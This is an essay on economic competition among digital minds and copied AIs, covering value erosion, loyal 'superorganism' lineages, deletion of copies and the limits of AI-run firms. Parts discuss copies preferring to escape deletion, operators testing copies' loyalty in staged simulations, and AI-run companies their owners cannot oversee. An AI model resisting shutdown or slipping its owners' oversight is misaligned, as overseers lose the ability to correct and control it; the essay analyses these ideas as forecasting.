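Alexander thinks the loss would go further. In *Growing Children for Bostrom's Disneyland*, a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, he discussed Bostrom's later description of the uninhabited society as "a Disneyland with no children". He argued that if minds could edit themselves and one another, Malthusian competition would eliminate everything that wasn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. He assumed that every agent competes with many others for survival, and that any disadvantage is fatal unless another advantage offsets it. Under those assumptions, a head start only delays an agent's death, and the survivors have no real choice because every option but one would kill them.

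His essay *Meditations on Moloch*, from the same year, describes the mechanism more generally. When people compete for one thing, someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or fail. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. In a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Alexander borrows Hanson's phrase "dream time" for the present, when art, science and love can still flourish. He predicts that advancing technology will create more chances to trade such things away.

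In his review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander describes how employers could edit workers' minds. They could reproduce the focusing effect of a stimulant such as Adderall in chosen parts of the brain, and restore a backup copy if something went wrong. If they also controlled the workers' reward centres, they could produce minds that never want to think about anything except their task. He saw almost no interesting difference between that world and an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land, in which companies run by algorithms trade with one another and no longer serve anyone.

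A mind that isn't maximally productive is eliminated only under certain conditions. In the earlier illustration, a mind's computer costs $2 an hour and the wage has fallen to $2. A mind that spends a tenth of its time on music earns an average of $1.80 an hour. It loses 20 cents an hour, and eventually it can't pay for its hardware. But it can survive if music makes its working hours about 11% more productive or if it has some other income. It can also survive if there are no equally able minds that skip music, because then nobody can push the wage down to $2.

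Hanson thinks many human traits help workers more than they hinder them. In his reply to the review, he said that breaks make even motivated people more productive, and that people whose minds wander can notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who concentrate on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help people build them. He also said that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was exactly the sort of person an economy of emulations would want to copy, "pretty much just as he is".

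His own idea of short-lived copies weakens his point about breaks. An employer could give one mind a holiday, make a thousand copies of it when it returned, and end each copy when it tired. All the copies would remember a holiday that only one mind had taken. Mind-wandering and friendship are harder to replace this way, because they are useful during the work itself.

Hanson also doubts that leaner rivals would be easy to make. The parts of the human mind evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and adapt them than to throw most of them out. This is plausible for early emulations, which engineers might be able to copy without understanding. The argument becomes less reassuring as research goes on, and Hanson said he was offering no long-term assurances. A mind built as an AI might also lack these human traits from the start.

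Property could protect minds that work less. A mind that lives on dividends can play music without using up its shares. Like Caplan's families, it could continue indefinitely if the law protected its property and it made few copies. Alexander assumed instead that rivals would eventually copy or steal any such advantage, or that its owner would use it up.

Alexander's agents also know which choice is likely to benefit them most. Commenters on his 2014 post objected that an agent surrounded by clever rivals would have to act on incomplete information, some of it planted by those rivals. He answered that such agents would still maximise their expected gain. That's fair, but maximising expected gain gives them a reason to be careful about which traits they cut. A lineage that gave up curiosity for a 2% gain this year might lose far more when its work changed.

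Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and claims that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This may be a good reply about human societies, where a little generosity can hold an agreement together, but it doesn't work well for selection, which can change how generous the population is. If minds that are 5% generous are copied less than fully selfish ones, later generations will be less generous.

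Competition therefore removes a trait when the trait uses more resources than it brings in, a variant that uses fewer is available, and no other source of resources sustains it. Friendship may well survive competition that eliminates stamp collecting.

### Poor, docile or miserable

Hanson separates poverty from mistreatment. *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, treats control over one's income, actions and pain as distinct property rights, and defines a slave as someone whose rights all belong to somebody else. A subsistence wage limits only income. Hanson's book adds that poor emulations could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. They also wouldn't feel the shame of low status that poor people feel today, he argues, because most of those around them would be poor too.

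Readers argued about this in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, another guide in the reading group on Bostrom's book. One pointed out that a typical poor person in the past didn't live like a slave. Another replied that minds indifferent to comfort would outcompete minds that comfort distracted from work. That is a reason to expect plain offices, or luxury that nobody notices much, but not pain. The guide treats happiness at work as uncertain, since it depends partly on whether happy minds work harder.

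Hanson asks critics to look at emulations' lives from the inside before condemning them, as he would ask parents to study a child's life before disowning the child. Alexander granted that on utilitarian grounds it is hard to argue against a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day because selection favoured people who feel that way. He still rejected it, saying that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food, and that he was willing to defend his own values even if they were provincial and arbitrary. Their disagreement is about values, so no forecast of what emulations will be like could settle it.

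Caplan's Econlib review makes a more factual objection. Hanson often reasons that emulations will behave as humans do, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. If they did, most of what Hanson infers from ordinary people would be wrong.

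Caplan (2016) later reasoned that most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. An ordinary employer has to guess what a worker is capable of, but the owner of an emulation could run a few dozen copies with their lives at stake, see what they achieved, and threaten later copies with horrible pain if they did less. Emulations bred for docility over generations would be unlikely to rebel.

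Caplan's argument implies that there would be both docile workers and tortured ones, but torture becomes less useful as selection for docility improves. He argued similarly on Econlib that docile workers are more profitable than workers who need coercion. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a loss of freedom and variety in character than to expect suffering. He also doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious, so he would consider this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe and nobody hurt.

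Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that how hard people work and how much they submit have varied widely without making them robots. For example, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He also said that threats of pain help only with the most routine, physical work, and that the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. Their success shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but not that they do it better than well-paid people.

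Supervision might be a problem for slave owners too. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey calculated that if a human owner checked on fast emulations once a day, the emulations would experience three or four years between checks, about as long as the longest voyages in the age of sail. Hanson noted that the first brain scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone killed them against their will, the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment.

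The history of slavery won't settle the question. Hanson wrote a quick survey of the research, but Bradley Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of its statements were wrong and others open to dispute. In any case, no slaveholder could edit what a slave wanted. Alexander thought that someone whose employer controlled their reward centre would be in a far more abject position than a slave. That person might also enjoy every minute of it, so an argument only about suffering would not address his worry.

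### Did competition give humans their values?

In a talk at a workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the idea that hard competition destroys values. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Millidge explained that improvements bring diminishing returns, and that energy spent on one ability is not available for another. Each species also creates opportunities for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals gain more by specialising against it and its advantage shrinks, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

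Something similar could happen among digital minds. If copies of one mind did nearly all the software testing, they would tend to overlook the same mistakes, and a mind that caught those mistakes would be worth more because it was rare. So Millidge gives a good reason to doubt that one lineage would do every job.

We can't learn much else about the fate of digital minds from plankton. They live at subsistence, so their example gives no reason to hope for higher incomes, and Millidge agreed that they presumably have no values. Alexander's bleakest scenario also has variety. He imagines tiny machines that act almost entirely on reflex and fill regions of space, with different kinds suited to asteroids, stars and empty space.

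Millidge's argument about humans is more important. Humans also came out of Malthusian competition, and they are capable of kindness and love. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight among themselves, so competition favored affection. Play and curiosity led animals to learn. Anger drove individuals to punish cheats, and even envy was useful, because it kept any one member of a group from becoming too powerful. Human societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty and justice. Alexander credits our values to a safe period of weak competition, but Millidge thinks that when competition relaxes, creatures mostly drift toward strange traits that nobody values.

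If Millidge is right, competition can create things worth having. Bostrom would agree, since he also says our pleasures were once adaptive, but he asks whether they would still be adaptive after conditions changed. Millidge answers by listing the conditions that cooperative values need.

For keeping bargains to be the better strategy, agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain anyone who breaks the rules. They must also be able to communicate, gain from dealing with one another, meet repeatedly, and remember how others behaved. Suppose that two minds each earn 3 when both keep a bargain and 1 when both cheat, while a mind that cheats an honest partner earns 5 and the partner earns nothing. If they will never meet again, cheating earns more. But suppose there is a 90% chance of another deal after each one, and that a mind never again trusts a partner who has cheated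 it. A mind that always keeps its bargains with an honest partner can then expect to earn 30 in total, and one that always cheats, 14. If the chance of another deal is below 50%, cheating earns more.

A copy made to work for a single afternoon may never deal with anyone twice, so it would have a selfish reason to be honest only if other minds held its dishonesty against its lineage.

Millidge's last condition is that agents can't calculate everything. He sees rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts that save people from working out each time whether they would get away with stealing.

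He doubts that digital minds would meet all these conditions. Some might become far more powerful than others, although he noted that a mind stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all its rivals together. Power might also be balanced among lineages or firms but very unequal within them. An employer who can delete a worker and start another copy has little to fear from that worker's anger, so firms could treat each other kindly while treating the minds they run harshly.

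Long lives make future dealings more likely, which favours honesty. But two immortal minds, one that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers, would have less to trade than two humans with many interests. Minds might also merge instead of trading.

Other doubts concern worlds with too little cheating. If minds could read one another's thoughts, deception might become impossible. Millidge expects cooperation to flourish in that case, but many human values exist to prevent cheating and would no longer be useful, which he thinks might be a good thing. Minds with enough computing power could also calculate the best time to betray a partner. They might find that there is never a good time, and so cooperate forever without holding any values in the moral philosopher's sense. Such a society could be peaceful and varied and still be the uninhabited one that Bostrom described,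 because repeated dealings reward honest behaviour whether or not anyone feels anything.

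## Whether copies of one mind would act as a single large group

A copy that will exist for only one afternoon has little selfish reason to be honest or work hard, but it might do both for the sake of its fellow copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour lineages whose members cared about each other in this way. His superorganisms are groups of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. If such groups won out, most of the small competing agents in Hanson's forecast would be parts of a much smaller number of large ones.

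Shulman's paper is about emulations, but in a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied its argument to any intelligent software that is easy to copy, and compared the result to social insects and many-celled animals. Hanson answered him in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thought it would be expensive to keep a large group of minds wanting the same things, and that ordinary contracts would deliver most of the benefits.

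### Working from a saved state

Shulman begins by observing that people work unevenly. They get tired, bored and distracted, and they produce nothing while asleep. An emulation's operator could save its state at regular intervals and find the state from which it works best. For each short task, the operator could start a copy from that state and delete the copy when the task is done, freeing the computer for another equally fresh copy.

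The operator can also split a longer job into pieces. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to read the papers in a case and then has twenty letters to write about it. One copy reads the papers and rests, and the operator saves its state again. Twenty copies made from that state then write one letter each, all alert and able to remember the papers.

Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The earlier example shows roughly why. Hardware there costs $2 an hour, and a mind that rests for sixteen hours a day needs $6 of hardware per hour of work. If that mind's average work is only 60% as good as its best, an hour's worth of its best work costs $10. A copy that starts at its peak and ends an hour later does the same work for $2. Hanson later made a similar estimate, expecting the short-lived copies in his book to cut costs by a factor of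 two or three, so he accepts much of this step.

An operator who could delete copies freely could also train them faster. Shulman imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. The operator could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments would be practical only if the operator could delete the failures and reuse their computers. Some improvements would work only on the mind they were developed for, so a lineage that made many of them would keep getting better in ways that other lineages couldn't use.

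### Holding values fixed

Under Shulman's procedure, an operator can select for loyalty as well as skill. A new copy starts with the motives of its saved state. Before relying on a state, the operator can give copies of it psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and watch their software run. Experience might change what a copy wants, so the operator deletes each copy after a limited time and starts a new one from the state that passed.

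Testing would take little time per worker if every copy started from the same state. Suppose the tests take 100,000 hours of copies' time, and the lineage then runs ten million copies for an hour each. The tests add 36 seconds per copy. Hanson's book also describes staged tests. His emulations agree to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality, and they are especially reliable in unusual situations because any such situation might be a simulation.

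Hanson's main objection is that deleting the copies throws away what they learned, such as how a particular client likes her contracts. The lineage could save the copy instead, but then it has two versions, and after a million jobs it might have a million. Hanson sees no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. A lineage that keeps only one version has to choose the one that does best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He expects such a lineage to innovate much less.

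The lineage could compromise by keeping a thousand specialist versions, but it would then have to test each one. If every version needed the full 100,000 hours, testing would take 100 million hours, ten times as long as the work. A brief test of whatever had changed might be enough, but Hanson doubts that values are so easy to isolate. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that any number of minds could hold using almost no resources. If values are instead mixed up with skills and habits, learning a new job may change them in ways that a brief test would miss.

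The mixing of values with knowledge in a mind matters only when a lineage wants copies that have learned different things but still share the same loyalties. A reset restores the whole mind, so it works whether or not anyone can find the values in it. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion of the exchange, therefore went too far in thinking that this mixing alone would undermine Shulman's argument.

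Another commenter in that discussion objected that light travels fast and information takes few resources to share, so the parts of a large system would pool what they learned. A reply, evidently from Hanson, explained that by "independently" evolving parts he meant only that nobody could predict one part perfectly by looking at the others, not that the parts were cut off from one another. The commenter thought this a very demanding standard, because a large group can tolerate a few rebels if they are too weak to threaten it. That seems right, since a superorganism has to keep disloyalty rare or harmless but doesn't need identical members.

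Hanson's objection about lost learning may be weaker for minds built as AIs. Beren Millidge (2026), in an essay he calls wildly speculative, notes that a language model with frozen weights (the numbers set during training) already behaves much like Shulman's saved state. Every session starts from the same model, which loses what it learned when the session ends. But he expects AIs to be much easier to merge than humans, because they may represent ideas in similar ways and could exchange parts of their minds directly. He imagines a "supermind" that sends out a submind to do a specialised task, lets it learn a little, and merges its findings back in.

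Millidge also used to argue that specialised systems would become more important, but now says the last few years have "pretty convincingly falsified" this, as general systems have become more dominant. So a single version might not be much worse at each job than a specialist. Neither point applies much to a lineage of emulations, since Hanson assumes that engineers would barely understand the brains they were copying.

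### Members who accept deletion

The procedure works smoothly only if copies don't mind being deleted. Shulman expected that a copy that cared mainly about itself would prefer to escape. The computer's owner could still switch it off, but might get little good work from it before then.

Shulman gave several reasons to think that willing minds already exist. One is that some people have a broad view of survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than being the same person. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

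That survey asked about a copy that replaces the original. A short-lived worker must instead accept that its own last hour will be lost while a copy made earlier carries on. In 1994, Hanson compared this to forgetting a party because one was too drunk. He expected evolution to favour minds that saw it this way, since they would risk making copies when others would refuse.

Other people might think deletion is death but still accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

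Copies with identical values can still conflict if those values are selfish. If a selfish mind makes a thousand copies, each will care most about itself, and they will fight over the same house. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that minds who all believe the individual is paramount won't form much of a superorganism. Shulman had a partial answer. Suppose Alice cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into two copies. She cares equally about both, so she would like each to care about the other as much as about itself. She therefore has a selfish reason to train unselfishness into her descendants before they exist.

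Hanson was less sure that families of copies would get along. In 1994 he expected some to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart, and thought a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different, including in its values. A copy that lasts an hour would hardly have time for this, but the longer-lived copies that manage the others would have time.

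In his reply to Shulman, Hanson argued that deletion doesn't require devotion to a superorganism. A mind can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including what resources it starts with and that it will end when it can no longer pay to live. Under ordinary property rights, farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land. Hanson expected some selection for minds that accept such deals peacefully, but much less than loyal devotion to a superorganism would require.

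He also suspected that making human minds more devoted to their teams would weaken something else, such as mental agility. His reason was that genetic and cultural evolution have been adapting human minds to loyal teams for a long time.

Using property and contracts within a lineage would also take few extra resources, Hanson argued, because the lineage needs courts and police anyway. However much its members love one another, they need protection from other lineages that might steal from them or enslave them. The same courts and police could then enforce the rules among copies of one mind.

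### Outbidding the rest

Under Shulman's argument about the market, a small advantage could matter a great deal, because an ordinary mind has nothing to spare once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware. Suppose its computer costs $2 an hour, it earns $2 an hour, and a superorganism gets 10% more work out of the same computer. The superorganism can keep making copies until the price of an ordinary hour's work falls to about $1.82. Ordinary minds would then lose 18 cents an hour, and those with no other income eventually couldn't pay for their hardware. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

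This is a strong argument that whatever gets the most work out of a computer will spread, but a weaker one that devotion will, because the market rewards the extra work whatever the reason for it. If a contract gets a self-concerned copy to do the same hour of work at its peak and then end, its lineage will be just as hard to outbid. Margins this thin would also ruin a superorganism whose loyalty made it 3% less productive than its rivals. The argument therefore shows that the advantages and disadvantages of shared values matter a great deal, but not which are larger.

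Hanson thought the drawbacks would usually outweigh the benefits on a large scale. Shared values don't guarantee that minds will act together. If a thousand copies of one programmer all want to fix a program and nobody divides up the work, they may all start with the same fault because they think alike. They need plans, messages and managers, as strangers do. Hanson also pointed out that values are more closely integrated within one brain than within a family or a species, and within a team or firm than within a nation.

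That pattern is fair evidence about organisms and people, but no group of them could restore a member to an earlier state or test a thousand copies of it. Shulman argues that these abilities would make shared values easier to ensure than they have ever been, though we can't estimate how much easier from past organisations.

In *Cooperate or Specialize*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave a historical reason to doubt that copies would act as one group just because they find it easier to be loyal to each other. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members had strong reasons to help one another. Industrial societies had to suppress clans, because industry needs people who will move to a new city, change jobs, and deal fairly with strangers, while clans encouraged people to stay put and favour their relatives. Hanson thought copies of one mind would be even more tempted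 to favour each other, so firms and cities of emulations would watch for this and avoid relying too much on any one lineage.

Suppose copies of one excellent accountant worked for two rival firms. Each firm would worry that its accountant was secretly helping the other, and might hire a slightly worse accountant from a different lineage instead. The first lineage would then lose a job because its copies were loyal to each other.

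Commenters on Overcoming Bias questioned whether cooperation and specialisation really conflict. One argued that cooperation with people outside the clan makes specialisation possible, and that new ways of cooperating could strengthen ties both inside and outside the clan. Another suggested that AI minds might keep their goals separate from their technical skills. Related minds could then share fixed goals while trading skills with other groups, much as genetically identical bacteria can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. This would avoid much of Hanson's objection, but it assumes that goals and skills can be separated, which he doubts.

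### Making fewer copies on purpose

A lineage with shared aims could also keep its numbers down. Shulman considered a lineage that has spent heavily on improving itself. If its members copy themselves as much as they can, they will drive their wages down to subsistence and recover little of what the research cost. Software companies avoid a similar problem by using patents and copyrights to stop unlicensed copying. Shulman expected this to be much harder with minds, because labour is a far larger share of a firm's costs than any program is today, so pirates would have more to gain. But if all the copies want the lineage to prosper, they can limit their own numbers without legal enforcement.

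In the earlier wage example, a lineage that controlled the whole trade would stop copying when the wage reached $4. If the trade began with 100 workers, the lineage would then have 15,625 copies and earn $31,250 an hour after paying for hardware. If one member secretly makes an extra copy and keeps its earnings, she gains $2 an hour. The extra worker lowers everyone else's hourly wage by about a hundredth of a cent, so the rest of the lineage loses about $2 an hour in total.

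A self-concerned member therefore has reason to cheat, and hardly anyone will notice the loss. If every member reasons this way, copying continues until the $31,250 disappears. If a member cares only about the lineage's total, it gains nothing by making the extra copy, so it has no reason to cheat.

Hanson raised the problem in 1994, sixteen years before Shulman's paper. He wrote that some families of copies "might want to formally centralize their decisions" about copying to control prices, so that individual copies would no longer be free to make more. He thought informal arrangements might be enough in other families. Shulman's version needs less enforcement than Hanson's, which relies on an agreement that some members may want to break, but it requires members who have no wish to defect. Under either version, the group would also have to protect its copies from pirates, since someone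 with no interest in restraint could multiply a stolen copy.

Shulman expected a superorganism to spend the profit on further experiments or other projects, so this wouldn't necessarily make life easier for the copies. They might still receive only their hardware and electricity while the lineage as a whole grew rich.

### Losing nine-tenths of the population

Shulman considered two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will destroy 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, a 90% chance of death is likely to deter them. Shulman argued that for a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than the deletion and replacement its members undergo every day. It could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and then replace the dead.

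A population that has lost 90% of its members needs about 3.3 doublings to recover. If it could double its hardware every three weeks, recovery would take about ten weeks.

Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but he questioned how much of it requires shared values, since other things also help groups act together. A point he made in 1994 suggests a more specific reply. Upload soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, whether or not they belong to anything like a superorganism. If self-concerned minds keep backups somewhere safe, the threat of retaliation frightens them less, and the contrast in Shulman's example shrinks. Hanson adds in his book that emulations would still fear the destruction war causes. A superorganism would have to fear it too, because it can't restore a copy without a computer, and the war may have destroyed the factories that make computers.

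The example also assumes that the first strike completely destroys the victim. That would be harder against another superorganism, which might grow back from one saved state hidden in a mine. The argument for striking first is therefore strongest when only one side is a superorganism. That situation is still frightening, and Hanson's reply does not rule it out.

### One large group or several

Hanson conceded that Shulman might have shown that organisations of emulations would be "at a somewhat larger scale", but not that one of them would encompass a civilisation. In a later note, he argued that larger groups would arise because intensive training is expensive, so the workers who do some range of tasks would all be copies of one thoroughly trained mind. These copies would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination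 on larger scales.

"Somewhat larger" could still mean an average of nearly a billion members per lineage, if the thousand lineages that earn most of the wages in Hanson's book also had most of the members in a world of a trillion minds. Hanson expects members of a lineage to trust one another more than families or identical twins do now, and to avoid arguing or competing among themselves. But he also expects shifting coalitions of lineages to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with wasteful lobbying and disruptive, sudden changes of policy. His lineages resemble superorganisms in many ways, but they are not united enough to act as one in everything.

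Shulman expected market competition to fill the population with superorganisms. He argued that they could then form a single worldwide group, or singleton, by agreement, because they could inspect one another more reliably than human governments can. Hanson's objections make superorganisms less likely to form, but his reply doesn't discuss whether those that did form could reach such an agreement.

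To judge how far unification would go, Millidge asks how much of the benefit of having independent minds a single supermind could reproduce by running its own subminds. He calls the shortfall the "internalization gap". If there is no gap and merging takes few resources, strong competition should lead toward one supermind. If independent minds explore ideas that a supermind wouldn't think of, several may survive. He also notes that weaker minds could form a coalition against whichever one threatened to win, and that several superminds could compete or cooperate. Nobody has measured the gap, so the question remains unresolved.

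Shulman thought that a singleton formed by superorganisms would reduce the risks of unrestrained competition. Without one, a few large groups could still compete almost as hard as many small minds. In a passage that a commenter quotes on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he expected a few "clans" to dominate each occupation, as a few firms now dominate each type of product. The table uses the earlier example of a trade in which a single lineage would hold the wage at $4, and again counts the original workforce as one unit. It assumes that the lineages are equally skilled and that each chooses how many copies to run while taking its rivals' numbers as given, a standard assumption in economic models of a few large firms.

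| Lineages in the trade | Hourly wage | Left after hardware, whole trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $312.50 |
| 2 | $2.67 | $234.40 |
| 5 | $2.22 | $112.50 |
| 10 | $2.11 | $59.40 |

With five lineages, the wage is only 22 cents above the cost of hardware, even though each lineage is perfectly united. If the lineages undercut one another's prices instead, two would be enough to push the wage down to $2. They could agree to limit their numbers, but each would then have the same reason to cheat the others that a selfish copy has to cheat its lineage.

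Shulman expected superorganisms to face severe competitive pressure. He wrote that in a Malthusian world, any real gain in productivity would let a superorganism expand enormously, while falling behind could push it below subsistence. Superorganisms would therefore experiment recklessly with their own minds, and might have to adopt changes that raised output at the risk of insanity or altered values. A saved state protects a lineage's values only while the lineage can stay competitive using it. If a rival's edited workers produce 10% more on the same computers, the lineage must edit its own workers or lose the hardware they run on.

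## What limits the size of an organisation of digital minds

The number of lineages in a trade affects how hard they compete, and that number depends on what stops the largest from absorbing the others. Human firms and states stop growing long before they have absorbed all their rivals. If they stop for reasons that apply only to humans, digital minds could end up in one enormous organisation or a few.

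The economist Ronald Coase started from the opposite puzzle: if markets work so well, why do firms exist? He answered that it costs something to use a market. A clothmaker who buys in all the work has to find a spinner, agree a price for each batch of yarn, and pay a lawyer to draw up contracts, while a manager can just tell an employee what to do. On Coase's theory, as the business school IMD summarises it, a firm keeps growing until it would cost as much to manage one more transaction as to buy the same thing on the market. So a firm gains by growing as long as

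gain from bringing one more activity inside > added cost of managing it

Suppose each activity a firm takes over saves it $10 in market costs. A larger firm is harder to run, so managing the 50th activity adds $5 to its costs and managing the 100th adds $10. The firm stops growing at 100 activities. If copying made management ten times cheaper, it would stop at 1,000. But if each activity cost $9 to manage regardless of the firm's size, it would never stop. Management costs limit a firm's size only if each additional activity costs more to manage as the firm grows. Showing that digital minds would coordinate more cheaply than humans therefore isn't enough to show that their organisations could grow without limit.

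Digital minds might also make markets cheaper to use, since software can compare suppliers and draft contracts quickly. If taking over an activity then saved only $1 instead of $10, the firm with the cheaper management would stop at 100 activities again.

### Delegates with their own aims

Large organisations are hard to run partly because of the principal–agent problem, which is that someone who delegates work can't be sure the delegate will pursue the same ends. Millidge used ancient Egypt as an example in his San Diego talk. Taxes from conquered land pay for more troops, who can conquer more land, so an empire ought to grow until it covers the world. But the pharaoh can't lead every army, so a general might decide that he should be pharaoh instead, and the officials who collect the taxes might keep them.

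Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that costs like these rise faster than the number of people, which is why companies stop growing even in industries that favour large ones. He imagined a company in which every worker is an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a human can) that tries to do what the chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid almost all the costs that come from differences in values. Considering output alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

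Some of the gain would come from better prices. Suppose one company has a monopoly on motors, and another has a monopoly on fans and needs a motor for each fan. Suppose also that there are no other costs, and that the public would buy 100 fans a day if they were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The motor company earns the most by charging $50 a motor. The fan company then earns the most by charging $75 a fan, and it sells 25. Together they earn $1,875 a day. If they merged and passed motors along at cost, they would earn the most by charging $50 a fan. They would sell 50 fans and earn $2,500 a day, which would leave both the owners and the customers better off.

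Divisions of a human company have trouble learning one another's true costs because each has reasons to misreport its own. Wei Dai pointed out that copies with the same values could ask one another and believe the answers.

Copies may not keep the same values, for the reasons Hanson gave, but an organisation could check their values if, as Millidge suggests, minds can read one another's thoughts. Checking would take computing power. However, if checking each mind takes 2% of the hardware it runs on, checking takes 2% of the total hardware in an organisation of any size, so it doesn't limit growth.

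Wei Dai's argument applies best to copies of a single AI. He thought organisations of emulations would stay smaller, because giving each job to the emulation that does it best would bring together minds with different values. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted in the comments on his post that an economy of AIs built separately for particular tasks would also have principal–agent problems. Wei Dai agreed, but took this as a reason to expect a single AGI to outcompete those AIs.

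Another of these problems, the difficulty owners have overseeing those who run their company, might get worse. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers on his podcast, described a company staffed entirely by AIs in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he was "25% sure" was roughly right. He expects shareholders to know as little about their company as they do now, while the AIs running it know everything. Even if copying makes the members loyal to the organisation, they may not serve its owners.

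### What the centre can know

Loyal delegates still have to tell the centre what they have learned. Patel gives the example of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who relies on filtered reports and can't follow every product or decision. If a report goes through five layers of managers and each layer passes on 80% of the important information it receives, about a third of that information reaches the top.

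Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw, through summaries or direct changes to its weights, and would keep sending out new specialised copies. He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this mind, and he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again."

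A central mind that receives information must still work out what it implies. If it needs one minute to absorb an hour of a copy's experience, a million working copies would give it almost 17,000 hours of absorbing to do every hour. It could divide this among 17,000 copies of itself, but those copies would then have to tell one another what they had found. Patel himself suggests in a footnote that minds might choose to keep their messages short, because compressing a message forces the sender to decide what matters. In that case, minds would still use summaries even if they could communicate perfectly, and a summary always leaves out something the worker who sent it knew.

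Shah made a similar point from his experience of large companies. His company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, even though his aims didn't conflict with the company's, and explaining all of it to everyone might not be worth it. Wei Dai answered with Hanson's idea that each division could run like a separate company, while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This is a good answer because the centre needs to know very little, but it describes something closer to a holding company than to Patel's single mind.

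By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that principal–agent costs are much larger than the other costs. Wei Dai still had some doubt because Hanson holds that shared values don't guarantee coordination. Wei Dai had looked for Hanson's explanation of what else coordination depends on, and had asked him for one, without success.

The speed of light also limits how closely a large organisation can work together. Millidge estimates that a mind the size of the Earth could think about as fast as a human, while one that surrounded a star would have perhaps one thought every few minutes. Delays matter more to faster minds: a signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, which a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as more than a minute. A worldwide organisation could still function, as human empires did with letters that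 took months, but its branches would have to make many decisions without consulting headquarters.

### Two agents and one program

Several recent experiments have tested how well AI agents divide work. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues wrote 155 pairs of programming tasks. In a simplified example, one agent has to make a sorting function ignore capitalisation, and the other has to add an option to sort in descending order. One programmer could easily do both, but if two agents each rewrite the same line, their versions may be impossible to combine. In other pairs, the changes don't conflict but have to work together, for example because one uses the other's output.

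The table shows how often the final program passed the tests for both tasks when copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked as the agents on 85 of the pairs.

| How the agents worked | Colliding tasks | Tasks that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent did both | 62% | 86% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Together, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Together, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
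| Together, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Together, with messages and each other's instructions | 56% | 83% |

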